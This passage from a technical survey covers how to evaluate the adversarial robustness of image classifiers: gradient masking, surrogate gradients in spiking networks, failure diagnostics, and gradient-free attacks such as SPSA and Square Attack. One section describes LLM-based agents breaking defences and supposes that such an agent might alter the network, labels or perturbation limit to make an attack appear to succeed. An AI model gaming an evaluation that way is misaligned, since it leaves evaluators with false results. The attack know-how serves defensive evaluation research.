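| Sigmoid | 21.2% |
| Rectangle | 24.9% |
| Piecewise exponential | 80.4% |
| Fast sigmoid | 82.6% |

An evaluator who happened to pick the fast sigmoid would have reported a very robust network. No surrogate was best in every case. The piecewise exponential did badly on this network, but it was the strongest of the seven on a spiking ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet.

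The arctangent and sigmoid surrogates differ in width as well as shape. The printed arctangent formula falls to half its height at a distance of 0.32 from the threshold, and the sigmoid formula at 1.76. The gap between their results may therefore be due as much to width as to shape.

Xu and colleagues also attacked networks with defences. One defence, HIRE, adds crafted noise to the images during training and comes with its own surrogate. On CIFAR-10, that surrogate gave the strongest attack and left 1.5% of the images correctly classified. On CIFAR-100 it left 32.0%, while the triangle surrogate left 4.1%. The surrogate used in training is therefore not always a good choice for an attack. Against a network adversarially trained with extra images from a diffusion model, the best surrogate left 44.0% and the worst 65.9%, a smaller range but still enough to change a ranking of defences.

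Their remedy is to try several surrogates at every step and keep the one that raises the real loss most. They tested this in an attack that must fool two adversarially trained networks at once. The attack succeeded on 23.2% of images with the arctangent surrogate alone and on 29.7% with all seven surrogates.

Some spiking networks are made by training an ordinary network and then converting its weights for use in spiking neurons. These are easier to attack because the attacker can use the original network's gradient. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary VGG-16 fooled its converted versions about 98% of the time, while the best surrogate attack on a converted VGG-16 reached 94.1%.

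### Attacks built on firing rates and potentials

If a spiking network's output doesn't depend on when its neurons spike, an attacker can ignore spike timing. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Bu, Ding et al., 2023) tested whether timing matters by shuffling the order of every neuron's spikes, and found that nearly all the information was in the number of spikes. Shuffling changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR10-DVS, a version of the dataset recorded with a camera that registers changes in brightness, accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.4%.

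Their attack therefore runs backpropagation on each neuron's average firing rate instead of on every time step, which requires a derivative of the rate with respect to the average input. For a neuron without leakage and with threshold θ, the true curve is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1 as the input rises from 0 to θ. The attack replaces this curve with a straight line over inputs from 0 to 2θ. The line extends past θ because real neurons receive uneven input and often have not reached their maximum rate at θ. For leaky neurons, the line has two pieces, with a gentle slope where the true rate is zero so that some gradient still passes through.

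At ε = 8/255, the attack raised FGSM's success rate against a spiking ResNet-17 from 84.2% to 92.9%. Five-step PGD had little room for improvement because it already succeeded on 99.9% of images with the training surrogate. Bu and colleagues tested only undefended networks, so these results don't show how well the attack works on a robust network.

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. With 100 steps of Auto-PGD, attacks succeeded 75.4% of the time using the training surrogate but 63.9% using the rate-based method. A surrogate from CVPR 2025 that adapts to how widely the neurons' potentials vary across a batch of images reached 69.3%, and HART, which combines firing rates with timing, reached 77.2%.

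The first two results contradict the papers that introduced the methods. According to Wang and colleagues, those papers compared attacks after only ten steps, which favors a gradient that raises the loss quickly at first, even if the loss then stops rising.

### Fitting the surrogate to each neuron

Wang and colleagues argue that no single width suits a whole network. Let $u$ be the distance between a neuron's potential and its threshold, and let the surrogate be a symmetric bump $g(u)$ with an area of 1. A narrow bump approximates the real threshold more closely and, in the noise-averaging picture, corresponds to adding less noise. But it is almost zero for a neuron whose potential is far from the threshold, so that neuron passes back almost no gradient.

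They measure this loss by the share of the bump's area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does:

$$G(u) = \int_{-|u|}^{|u|} g(v)\, dv$$

A $G$ near 1 means the neuron is far out in the tail. The true derivative has all its area at the threshold, so $G = 1$ at every other potential. $G$ measures where the neuron is on the bump, not how large the derivative is. When the bump is extremely wide, $G$ is near 0, but the derivative is also very small.

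The sharpness of the bump is a number α, and raising α makes it narrower and taller. The method looks for the largest α that keeps the average of $G$ below a chosen limit $A$. Because the bump falls away on both sides, $G$ rises ever more slowly with distance. For a curve of that shape, the average of $G$ is never more than $G$ at the average distance. It is therefore enough to set

$$\alpha = \frac{\omega}{\text{average of } |u|}$$

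where ω is the value of $\alpha |u|$ at which $G$ reaches $A$. For the arctangent surrogate,

$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left(1 + (\pi\alpha u/2)^2\right)}, \qquad G(u) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\pi\alpha |u|}{2}\right), \qquad \omega = \frac{2}{\pi}\tan\left(\frac{\pi A}{2}\right)$$

With $A = 0.87$, a typical setting, ω is about 3.07. A neuron that is usually 0.1 from its threshold gets a sharpness of 31, and its derivative at that distance is about 0.63. A neuron that is usually 2 away gets a sharpness of 1.5, and its derivative there is about 0.03. This is small but not zero, whereas the triangle used in training is zero beyond a distance of 1.

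The average distance is not known in advance and changes as the attack alters the image. The attack therefore keeps two running estimates for every neuron at every time step, and updates them at each iteration:

$$M \leftarrow 0.9\,M + 0.1\,|u|, \qquad S \leftarrow 0.9\,S + 0.1\,\big||u| - M\big|, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\omega}{M + 1.5\,S}$$

$M$ estimates the average distance and $S$ how much it varies. $M$ starts at 1 and $S$ at 0. If a neuron's distance stays at 0.2, α is 3.0 after the first iteration and gradually rises towards 15. The term with $S$ widens the bump for neurons whose potential varies.

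Even with this surrogate, PGD and Auto-PGD were still improving after hundreds of steps, so the group also changed the attack's update rule. Their attack, stable adaptive PGD (SA-PGD), keeps a running average of each pixel's gradient and divides it by a running measure of that gradient's size. If a pixel's gradient keeps changing sign, its average is close to zero and the pixel barely moves, while an ordinary signed step would push it back and forth. SA-PGD also caps each pixel's change at the current step size and keeps the total perturbation within ε.

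### How far accuracy fell

Wang and colleagues trained their own spiking networks with published defences and attacked them at ε = 8/255. They report success rates without saying which images the percentages refer to. On CIFAR10-DVS, however, every success rate and every clean accuracy is an exact multiple of 0.1%. That is what a test set of 1,000 recordings would produce if the rates refer to the whole set, including recordings that the network misclassified anyway. On that reading, accuracy under attack is 100% minus the success rate:

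| Dataset and training | No attack | Training surrogate, Auto-PGD | HART, Auto-PGD | Adaptive surrogate, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 78.69% | 24.62% | 22.78% | 11.56% |
| CIFAR-10, with a penalty on the weights | 80.03% | 29.19% | 26.85% | 13.56% |
| CIFAR-10, with a sparse-gradient penalty | 77.93% | 39.18% | 34.23% | 23.00% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 81.06% | 33.73% | 29.37% | 20.44% |
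| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 51.90% | 11.78% | 10.12% | 6.81% |
| CIFAR-100, with a sparse-gradient penalty | 52.11% | 17.16% | 14.91% | 12.32% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, adversarial training | 79.70% | 63.90% | 64.60% | 50.90% |

On CIFAR-10, the new attack lowers accuracy by 13 to 16 points more than the training surrogate does. If the success rates referred only to images the network originally classified correctly, the first row would be 19.4% and 9.1% instead of 24.62% and 11.56%, which is a similar result.

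Further runs on the first network separate the effects of width, adaptation and optimiser. With SA-PGD and the triangular surrogate used in training, accuracy was 24.89%, so the new optimiser did not strengthen the attack with the old surrogate. Using the best single width for the whole network lowered accuracy to 18.93%, and fitting the width to each neuron lowered it to 10.47%. The surrogate's shape mattered less once the width adapted, with four of the five shapes tested giving between 10.5% and 11.6% and the rectangle giving 13.2%.

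The largest correction was for the parallel spiking neuron, which has no reset and learns its own thresholds. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network of this type kept 56.57% accuracy under SA-PGD when the attack used HART, 21.38% when it used the training surrogate, and 1.44% when it used the adaptive surrogate. HART's formulas assume a particular kind of neuron, and here they gave the attack poor gradient directions.

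The adaptive surrogate did not always give the strongest attack. When the network turned each pixel into random spikes, HART reduced accuracy to 36.40% and the adaptive surrogate to 37.16%. The figures in the table also do not seem to be final. Allowing more for variation in the potentials lowered the first network's accuracy from 11.56% to 10.70%, and attack success rates were still rising slowly after 1,000 steps.

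### Does a sparser gradient make a network more robust?

The sparse-gradient penalty in the table, a defence from 2024, adds a term to the training loss that pushes the network's gradient with respect to the image towards having few large entries. If the network actually responds to fewer pixels, an attacker has fewer useful pixels to change. But the penalty could also hide the network's weaknesses, because signed attacks cannot use a pixel whose gradient entry is zero, and tiny entries easily mislead them.

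The evidence so far suggests that at least some of the defence's benefit is real. On CIFAR-10, it beat plain adversarial training by 14.6 points when the attack used the training surrogate, and by 11.4 points under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-100, its lead stayed at about 5.5 points. If masking explained the whole advantage, a better surrogate should have removed more of it.

These tests don't rule out masking. Wang and colleagues used only attacks that follow gradients, and a defence that thins out gradients could slow all of them, even the strongest. Their attack had not fully converged on any of the networks. A gradient-free attack, or adversarial examples transferred from a network without the penalty, would be a more independent check. The penalty on the weights, which limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, did worse. Its lead over plain adversarial training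 on CIFAR-10 shrank from 4.6 points to 2.0.

### Why training tolerates a surrogate that misleads an attack

Training can work with a crude surrogate gradient because the weights adapt to it. Over thousands of steps, errors on different images partly cancel, and any solution that classifies well is acceptable. An attacker has only one image and fixed weights, and needs the right gradient sign for most of the pixels that matter. Neurons with potentials far from the threshold may contribute nothing to a training step without doing much harm, but an attack may need to change those same neurons to succeed.

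The training surrogate is still a sensible starting point. It was good enough for binarized networks once the logits were rescaled, and it beat two surrogates designed for attacks against adversarially trained spiking networks. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, it raised the loss faster than the adaptive surrogate at first but later fell behind. A short attack with the training surrogate can therefore appear complete when it has only stalled.

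This affects the defences as well as their evaluation. Adversarial training for spiking networks usually generates its examples with five to ten steps of PGD, using the training surrogate. The networks in the table trained on examples from five such steps, a much weaker attack than the one that later broke them. The same was true of the thermometer-encoded network. Training with the adaptive surrogate would be slow, because its advantage appears only after many steps and each step takes longer. A hundred steps on a batch of 256 images took 15.4 seconds, compared with 11.3 for the training surrogate.

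## How can an evaluator tell that a gradient attack has failed?

An attack that leaves an image correctly classified may have missed an adversarial example, so an evaluator has to test the attack itself. The evaluator can compare it with attacks that should do worse, measure how its search progresses, or run it on a network with a known weakness.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect the gradient:

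- A one-step attack fools the network more often than an attack with many steps. The longer attack can correct its course after each step, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker could have run the same black-box attack, so the extra information must have misled the search.
- An attack with no limit on the changes does not fool the network on every image. With ε = 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, including one from a different class, so an adversarial example always exists.
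- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. Random changes to many pixels mostly cancel, so a region that random points can hit should be easy for a working gradient to reach.
- A larger ε does not make the attack more successful. The region permitted at a small ε lies inside the region permitted at a larger one, so true robust accuracy can only stay level or fall.

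If the unlimited attack finds no adversarial example for an image, that alone proves the attack failed, without a second attack for comparison. But it only proves that the search can fail, not that it fails within the ε of interest, since the example it missed may lie far outside that limit. Random search is informative only when it finds an adversarial example. If 100,000 random points all fail to fool the network, adversarial examples probably make up less than 0.003% of the permitted region, but they can easily be rarer than that.

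Comparing attacks with different numbers of steps can also reveal a failure. In the 2019 tests on MNIST, ten signed steps lowered a ReLU network's accuracy far more than a PGD attack with 10,000 steps per image, which showed that the PGD attack was weak. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* suggests also checking whether a one-step attack does much worse than one with many steps. One CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples at 16/255 classified 71.0% of clean images correctly, 88.5% under FGSM and none under PGD. Its gradient is useless to an attacker at the original image but not along PGD's path. However, an undefended network also classified 24.5% correctly under FGSM and none under PGD, so a gap alone does not prove masking.

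### Why passing all five proves so little

Most of the signs compare one attack with another, so they do not appear when both attacks fail. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* tested the defence Feature Scatter at ε = 8/255 and found 71.5% accuracy under FGSM, 67.5% under PGD and 67% under the gradient-free attack SPSA. Doubling ε lowered accuracy under PGD to 61.5%, and removing the limit on perturbation size lowered it to zero. None of these results is clearly a warning sign, yet AutoAttack reduced accuracy at ε = 8/255 to 39%.

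Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case, but designers of random defences began to treat a clean result as evidence that they had not obfuscated the gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, answered with a counterexample called parametric noise injection. This defence, which Rakin, He and Fan had proposed in 2019, adds fresh noise to a network's weights or layer outputs every time it runs:

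$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha_i\, \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $v_i$ is a weight or an output, and $\sigma$ is the spread of these values in the layer. Adversarial training sets the strength $\alpha_i$ along with the weights.

According to its designers, the defence showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues took that result from the original paper, but their own figures agree with it on the first sign, since ten steps of PGD always did more damage than one step of FGSM. They then averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step. For a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with ε = 4/255, the accuracies were:

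| Where the noise goes | No attack | PGD | PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | not needed |
| Weights, one strength per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Weights, one strength per channel | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| Weights, one strength per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| Layer outputs, one strength per layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| Layer outputs, one strength per channel | 81.92% | 55.92% | 43.34% |

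The noise seemed to add between 4 and 12 points of robustness. With averaging, every noisy network did worse than the one without noise. The noisy networks still kept some robustness, presumably because all these networks had been adversarially trained.

The five signs mostly detect searches that get stuck, so they can miss noise, which only slows a search down. Each noisy gradient is partly right, so more steps and a larger ε still help. The noise also disturbs black-box attacks, so they gain no advantage over gradient attacks. Part of the drop may come from extra computation, because averaging uses 25 times as many gradients. Plain PGD with 250 steps would have been a useful control, because noise also averages out over a long search. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist but accept that this would still miss some cases.

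### Does the loss rise as much as the gradient predicts?

A more direct test checks the gradient's prediction against what happens. A signed step of size η should raise the loss by about η times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Slope*, divide this prediction by the actual change:

$$S(x) = \frac{\eta \sum_i |g_i|}{J(x + \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(g)) - J(x)}$$

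A value near 1 means the prediction was accurate. A value between 0 and 1 means the loss rose by more than predicted, which helps the attacker. A negative value means the step lowered the loss.

Pintor and colleagues tried the metric on four networks, two of them with obfuscated gradients, and it identified both. One was a k-winners-take-all network, which scored −0.002 on an example image. Each layer of this network passes on only its $k$ largest activations, so the output jumps whenever their ranking changes. The other was a distilled network, which scored 0.000 with cross-entropy but 1.003 when the attack used the logits. The metric therefore depends on the loss as well as the network. An undefended network scored 0.260 and an adversarially trained one 1.188.

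On non-smooth networks, slope depends heavily on the choice of gradient and step size. In the fragile staircase classifier, the gradient is zero and the step leaves the loss unchanged, so $S$ is zero divided by zero. With the pseudogradient of 5.4 instead, the predicted increase in loss for a step of 0.05 from 0.48 is 0.27. The actual increase is 1.00, so $S$ is a healthy 0.27. But a step of 0.01 does not reach the next stair and leaves the loss unchanged, so the evaluator should use steps as large as the attack will take.

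Averaging the metric over many inputs, as Pintor and colleagues did, can also hide masking. If the loss is the earlier function $x + 0.0001\sin(10^6 x)$ and the steps are 0.01, the derivative points the wrong way at almost half of the inputs, and the scores are large and negative at some inputs and large and positive at others. The average is still close to 1, so an evaluator should look at the share of inputs with negative scores.

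Another measure, used in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, is the cosine similarity between the change FGSM makes in one gradient step and the change PGD makes in ten, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Across 25 CIFAR-10 networks, it was one of the two measures that best matched other evidence of masking. Nine published defences without clear signs of masking scored between 0.65 and 0.77 at 8/255, while Feature Scatter scored 0.48. The FGSM-trained network whose accuracy fell to zero under PGD scored 0.07, but an undefended network scored 0.06. A low score is therefore weak evidence of masking without a robust network of the same architecture for comparison. A high score could also mean that both attacks failed in the same way.

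Durgule gives another reason not to treat steady gradients during an attack as evidence of robustness. On FashionMNIST, a network trained at ε = 0.2 kept 68.24% accuracy under PGD at that limit, while one trained at 0.1 kept 8.35%. Yet the cosine similarity between the first successive gradients was only 0.20 in the first network, compared with 0.76 in the second. Without results from a gradient-free attack, however, masking could still explain some of the 68.24%.

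Durgule also found that the loss rose similarly in both networks, and concluded that loss curves aren't a reliable guide to robustness. This evidence is weaker because the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks kept similar accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%. Durgule considers the number of steps before the first misclassification a better guide. That measure clearly separated the undefended network from the others, but at ε = 0.1 the two adversarially trained networks differed little in how many images they still classified correctly.

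### Six indicators and their fixes

Knowing that an attack has failed does not say how to repair it. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, link each of six failures to a measurement and a fix:

| Failure | What triggers the indicator | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by at least 10% on average across 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 | Average the gradient over random draws or nearby inputs |
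| Silent success | The search found an adversarial example but the attack returned another image | Return the best image found |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a different step size |
| Failed transfer | The image fools the stand-in network but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
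| Unlimited attack fails | The attack misses an image even with no ε | A different loss |

The four most widely used attack libraries all had the silent success bug. Their PGD code returned the last image of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the network.

The group applied the indicators to seven defences with 100 test images each. The table also shows the better result of two versions of Auto-PGD:

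| Defence | Indicators triggered by the original attack | Original attack | Auto-PGD | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradient, unlimited attack | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable loss, silent success, unfinished search, unlimited attack | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Unstable loss, silent success, unfinished search | 32% | 12% | 0% |
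| Ensemble of diverse networks | Unfinished search, unlimited attack | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial inputs | Unfinished search, unlimited attack | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradient, failed transfer | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Unfinished search, unlimited attack | 75% | 2% | 3% |

Auto-PGD did about as well as the repaired attacks on four defences but much worse on the other three, all of which involve jumps or random choices. An evaluator therefore most needs the diagnosis when the network is non-smooth.

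The attacks on two control networks, one undefended and one adversarially trained, triggered none of the indicators. This is encouraging, but two controls are too few to give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. Other researchers had already broken most of the seven defences, so the test was also easier than judging a new defence. In the version published in 2022, Pintor and colleagues added six models from a widely used benchmark and concluded that the models' reported robustness might be unreliable.

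The first indicator is too lenient for some logic-like networks because it triggers only if the whole gradient is zero, and the true gradient of an RBFI network has up to ten nonzero entries out of 784. It would also miss a badly chosen surrogate in a spiking network, because the surrogate gives a nonzero gradient. As the group points out, an evaluation that triggers no indicators may still miss adversarial examples that a stronger attack would find.

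### Planting an adversarial example

Another way to test an attack is to plant an adversarial example and check whether the attack finds it. Suppose that FGSM with ε = 0.05 fails at 0.48 on the robust staircase classifier, which changes its answer at 0.6. The evaluator can move the final threshold so that the answer changes at 0.5, which puts an adversarial example within reach, and run FGSM again. It still fails, so its first failure was not evidence of robustness. An attack that uses the pseudogradient finds the planted example, so its failure on the original classifier is stronger evidence of robustness.

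In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose a general test for attacks that are too weak. They keep every layer of the network except the last and fit a new two-class output layer on points around an image, so that at least one point within ε of the image gets the other label. Any competent attack should then find such a point. They applied the test to thirteen defences whose original evaluations had been too optimistic. In eleven cases the original attack failed the test, while the stronger attack that later broke the defence passed it.

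This test is particularly useful for non-smooth networks because it leaves the steps, maxima and thresholds in the lower layers unchanged. However, it can miss problems caused by the original output layer, which it replaces. If the original network has huge logits and the new output layer has small ones, an attack could pass the test and still fail on the original because of saturation. The planted example may also be easier to find than the real ones.

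### A skip connection that hid the gradient

Evaluators often rely on a fixed suite of automated attacks instead of such diagnoses. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, show that this can fail badly even when every layer is differentiable. They placed a small convolutional denoising network in front of a trained classifier. This front end has a skip connection, which adds the input to the output of the other layers, so it computes $x + r(x)$, where $r$ is a learned correction. Designers normally use skip connections to help gradients pass through a network. They trained only the front end, on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and with a tiny learning rate of about $10^{-6}$.

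They also built defences that pick one of three such networks at random on every run. The accuracies on 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255 were:

| Network | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91% | 0% | 1% | not run |
| ResNet-18 with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three ResNet-18s | 92% | 2% | 76% | not run |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

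The single network with a front end also kept 75% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, but the suite's gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 1%. Choosing randomly among three ordinary networks resisted Square Attack but not PGD. The combined defence resisted both kinds of attack, keeping 70% accuracy under averaged gradient attacks followed by Square Attack. With classifiers given mild adversarial training, it kept 90.8%, but a tailored attack reduced this to 18.2%.

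Several results exposed the masking. Accuracy fell slowly as ε grew and did not reach zero even at ε = 1. Against single networks, attacks that estimated slopes from the outputs did much better than attacks that used the gradient, whereas against ordinary adversarially trained networks they did worse. The most decisive evidence came from BPDA, which used the identity in place of the front end because the front end barely changes the image. Boytsov and colleagues also made adversarial examples on the bare classifier and ran them through the complete network, which gave the 18.2%.

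They do not explain how the front end hides the gradient. Plausibly, $r(x)$ is small but changes very quickly. The derivative of the front end is the identity plus the derivative of $r$, and the second term can be much larger than the first even if $r$ hardly alters the image. The ripple function above hides its gradient in the same way. This would explain why ignoring $r$ on the backward pass restores a useful direction.

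Users could easily miss the problem because, when AutoAttack detects a randomised defence, it prints a warning and suggests a version for such defences that contains only gradient attacks.

### Faster screens

Two projects from 2026 aim to screen networks before computationally demanding attacks begin. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) measures the average length of the gradient, the gap between white-box and black-box attacks, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise, and flags a network if at least two of these exceed their thresholds. The reported detection rate is 92% on 12 configurations with known masking. But Talluri chose the gradient-length threshold to reach that rate on the same 12 configurations, so the rate does not show how well the screen works on new networks.

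The threshold also flags only gradients longer than 0.1, so a staircase-shaped loss with no gradient at all would pass. In a test on ten leading CIFAR-10 models, it flagged a fast adversarially trained network with an average gradient length of 0.14. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* reports a length of 0.011 for the same model and finds no signs of masking. Different preprocessing might explain the discrepancy, but a fixed threshold is of little use if the measurement can vary this much.

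Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, compute one gradient per image and run no attack. They reduce the gradient to its signs, find the edges in both the image and the sign pattern, and score how well the edges match. The idea is that robust networks tend to respond to the visible structure of an image. Across 38 classifiers and vision-language models, the score used ten unlabelled images and ranked 83.72% of model pairs in the same order as PGD, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

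The edge score is useful for deciding which models to attack first, as the group presents it, but it is not a test for masking. The reference rankings come from PGD and AutoAttack, so the score could reproduce their mistakes, and the reported comparisons include no network with known masking. A gradient with ten nonzero pixels has almost no edges to match, so the score would probably be low for an RBFI network whether or not it was robust. Disagreements between the score and an attack may be more informative than agreements. PGD ranked one vision-language model as the most robust of seven, while the edge score usually put it fifth. Masking could produce such a gap, and a gradient-free attack on that model would be an easy way to check.

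### AI agents that write attacks

In these examples, people broke defences by studying each one and writing a suitable attack. AI agents can now do some of that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many defences agents built on large language models could break when given the code. The best agent on simplified defences, written like homework exercises, broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real ones. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. These results date from March 2025, and current agents are almost certainly much better, but the reversal in ranking still shows that success on tidy exercises is a poor guide to success on research code.

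Agents let an evaluator try many tailored attacks with less effort before publishing a robustness figure. Anyone can easily verify a successful attack by running the real network on the altered image and checking that no pixel changed by more than ε. That check should run outside the agent's control, in case the agent has changed the network, the labels or the limit. An agent's failure to break a defence is much weaker evidence. It becomes more informative if the same agent can break similar defences with known weaknesses, which applies the planted-example idea to the attacker.

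### A procedure for non-smooth networks

Pintor and colleagues recommend repairing the gradient on a few images before attacking the whole test set, then checking the search. The steps below extend their protocol to networks with thresholds, maxima or spikes.

1. List every operation that rounds, picks a maximum, makes a random choice or repeats many times. On about ten images, count how many gradient entries are zero and check whether the logits saturate the loss.
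2. Keep the real network on the forward pass. For each troublesome operation, prepare several pseudoderivatives that differ in width as well as shape. Use a difference of logits as the loss, or rescale the logits.
3. If the network is random, average the gradient over more and more draws until its signs settle.
4. Compare the predicted and actual changes in the loss, image by image, for steps as large as the attack will take. Replace any pseudoderivative that often predicts the wrong direction.
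5. Plant adversarial examples in a copy of the network and run the attack on it. If the attack misses many of them, return to step 2.
6. Attack the full test set from several starting points and keep the best image from each search. Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. Count an image as robust only if it survives every run with every pseudoderivative.
7. Raise ε in stages up to 1, starting from the original image so that random starts can't do the attack's work. Accuracy should fall to zero.
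8. Try a one-step attack, random search, a gradient-free attack and adversarial examples from a smooth version of the network. If any of them fools the network on an image that survived step 6, find out why before going on.
9. Release the weights and the attack code, and invite other people and AI agents to do better. Report the share of images that survived everything as an upper bound on true robust accuracy, along with the settings of every attack.

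## What can settle the question when no gradient can be trusted?

An evaluator with no usable gradient can still run the network on altered images and compare the outputs. This can uncover adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, but it can't show that none exist. Only a proof that covers every permitted input can do that, and some networks with useless gradients are fairly easy to reason about.

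### Estimating a slope from outputs

SPSA, or simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, is the gradient-free attack that exposed masking in the Laplacian random feature classifiers. For each random direction of +1s and −1s, it runs the network twice, once a step δ forwards from the image and once a step δ backwards. If the loss is smooth and δ is small, the measured slope is close to the sum of every gradient entry times its random sign. Multiplying this slope by the sign for component $i$ gives that component's gradient entry, plus terms from the other components that are positive as often as negative. Averaging over more directions cancels these terms, but slowly. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 components, 32 directions get about 54% of the signs right and 8,192 get 95%, if all the gradient entries are the same size.

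The step δ has a finite length, so SPSA can detect a jump that a derivative can't. In the fragile staircase classifier, the true gradient at 0.48 is zero. With δ = 0.03, SPSA compares the loss at 0.51 with the loss at 0.45 and finds a slope of (1.31 − 0.31)/0.06, or about 17, which has the right sign. With δ = 0.01, both points are on the same stair, so the estimate is zero.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used SPSA with 8,192 directions per step to attack defences whose gradients were missing or vanished. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, JPEG compression had 15% accuracy against adversarial examples made on the undefended network, but 0% against SPSA. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to 10%, close to the 9% that BPDA reached. The two attacks rely on different approximations, so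 their agreement makes it more likely that PixelDefend is this weak.

SPSA can also check a gradient attack that seems to work. An adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, which succeeded on only 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar check, with 61.1% under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA. It also compares the two attacks image by image and finds that SPSA rarely did better. That comparison is more informative than the totals, because SPSA could break fewer images overall and still break some that PGD cannot. The check is less reliable when SPSA samples few directions. Yadav and colleagues (2026) used 16 or 32 per step, hundreds of times fewer than 8,192.

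### Random search with squares

Square Attack does not estimate a slope at all. It proposes a change, runs the network, and keeps the change if the true class's lead over the best wrong class shrinks. *Square Attack* (2019) gives the steps for a limit of ε per pixel:

1. Add vertical stripes to the image, each one pixel wide, choosing +ε or −ε at random for each stripe and colour.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, set every pixel in the square to its original value plus ε or minus ε.
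3. Clamp the result to valid pixel values and run the network. Keep the change if the lead is smaller than before, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat with squares that get smaller on a fixed schedule, until the network errs or the budget of runs is used up.

Square-shaped changes work well against convolutional networks, whose filters process small square patches. On an undefended ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, the attack fooled the network on every image, after 73 runs on average. Changing the same number of scattered pixels also fooled it on every image, but took 339 runs.

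The attack does particularly well against networks that mask their gradients. The table shows accuracy under attack. In the first row, the attack can change the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 2.5, whereas the network had trained against changes limited by ε. The other rows show the logit-pairing and logit-squeezing networks of Mosbach and colleagues.

| Network | PGD, one start | PGD, many starts | Square Attack, one run |
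|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 69.2% | 36.0% (100 starts) | 2.4% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing, ε = 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% (10,000 starts) | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing, ε = 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% (10,000 starts) | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing, ε = 16/255 | 2.8% | 0.0% (100 starts) | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing, ε = 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% (100 starts) | 7.2% |

On MNIST, running PGD from 10,000 starts of 200 steps each takes two million gradients per image, while one run of Square Attack takes at most 20,000 network outputs. SPSA left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy. Its result probably differs from Square Attack's because SPSA measures slopes over short distances, while Square Attack tests changes as large as ε allows. But in the last row, repeated PGD found many adversarial examples that Square Attack missed.

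### How AutoAttack combines attacks

Each kind of search misses some adversarial examples that others find, so Croce and Hein combined several in AutoAttack, released in 2020. The standard version uses four attacks. Two are forms of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy loss and the other with a loss that avoids saturation because multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that moves the image into another class. The fourth is Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

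Three of these attacks follow gradients, so if a network's gradients are useless, the result depends almost entirely on Square Attack. For example, on the skip-connection front end that Boytsov and colleagues built, the gradient attacks left accuracy at 75%, while Square Attack reduced it to 1%.

Randomised networks are harder for Square Attack because it may keep a change that seemed to help only because of the network's randomness on that run. Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tried a few thousand random perturbations per image against a randomised MNIST classifier, and its accuracy fell below 50%. They traced the drop to the large random variation in the classifier's scores rather than to the perturbations.

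### The k-winners-take-all defence

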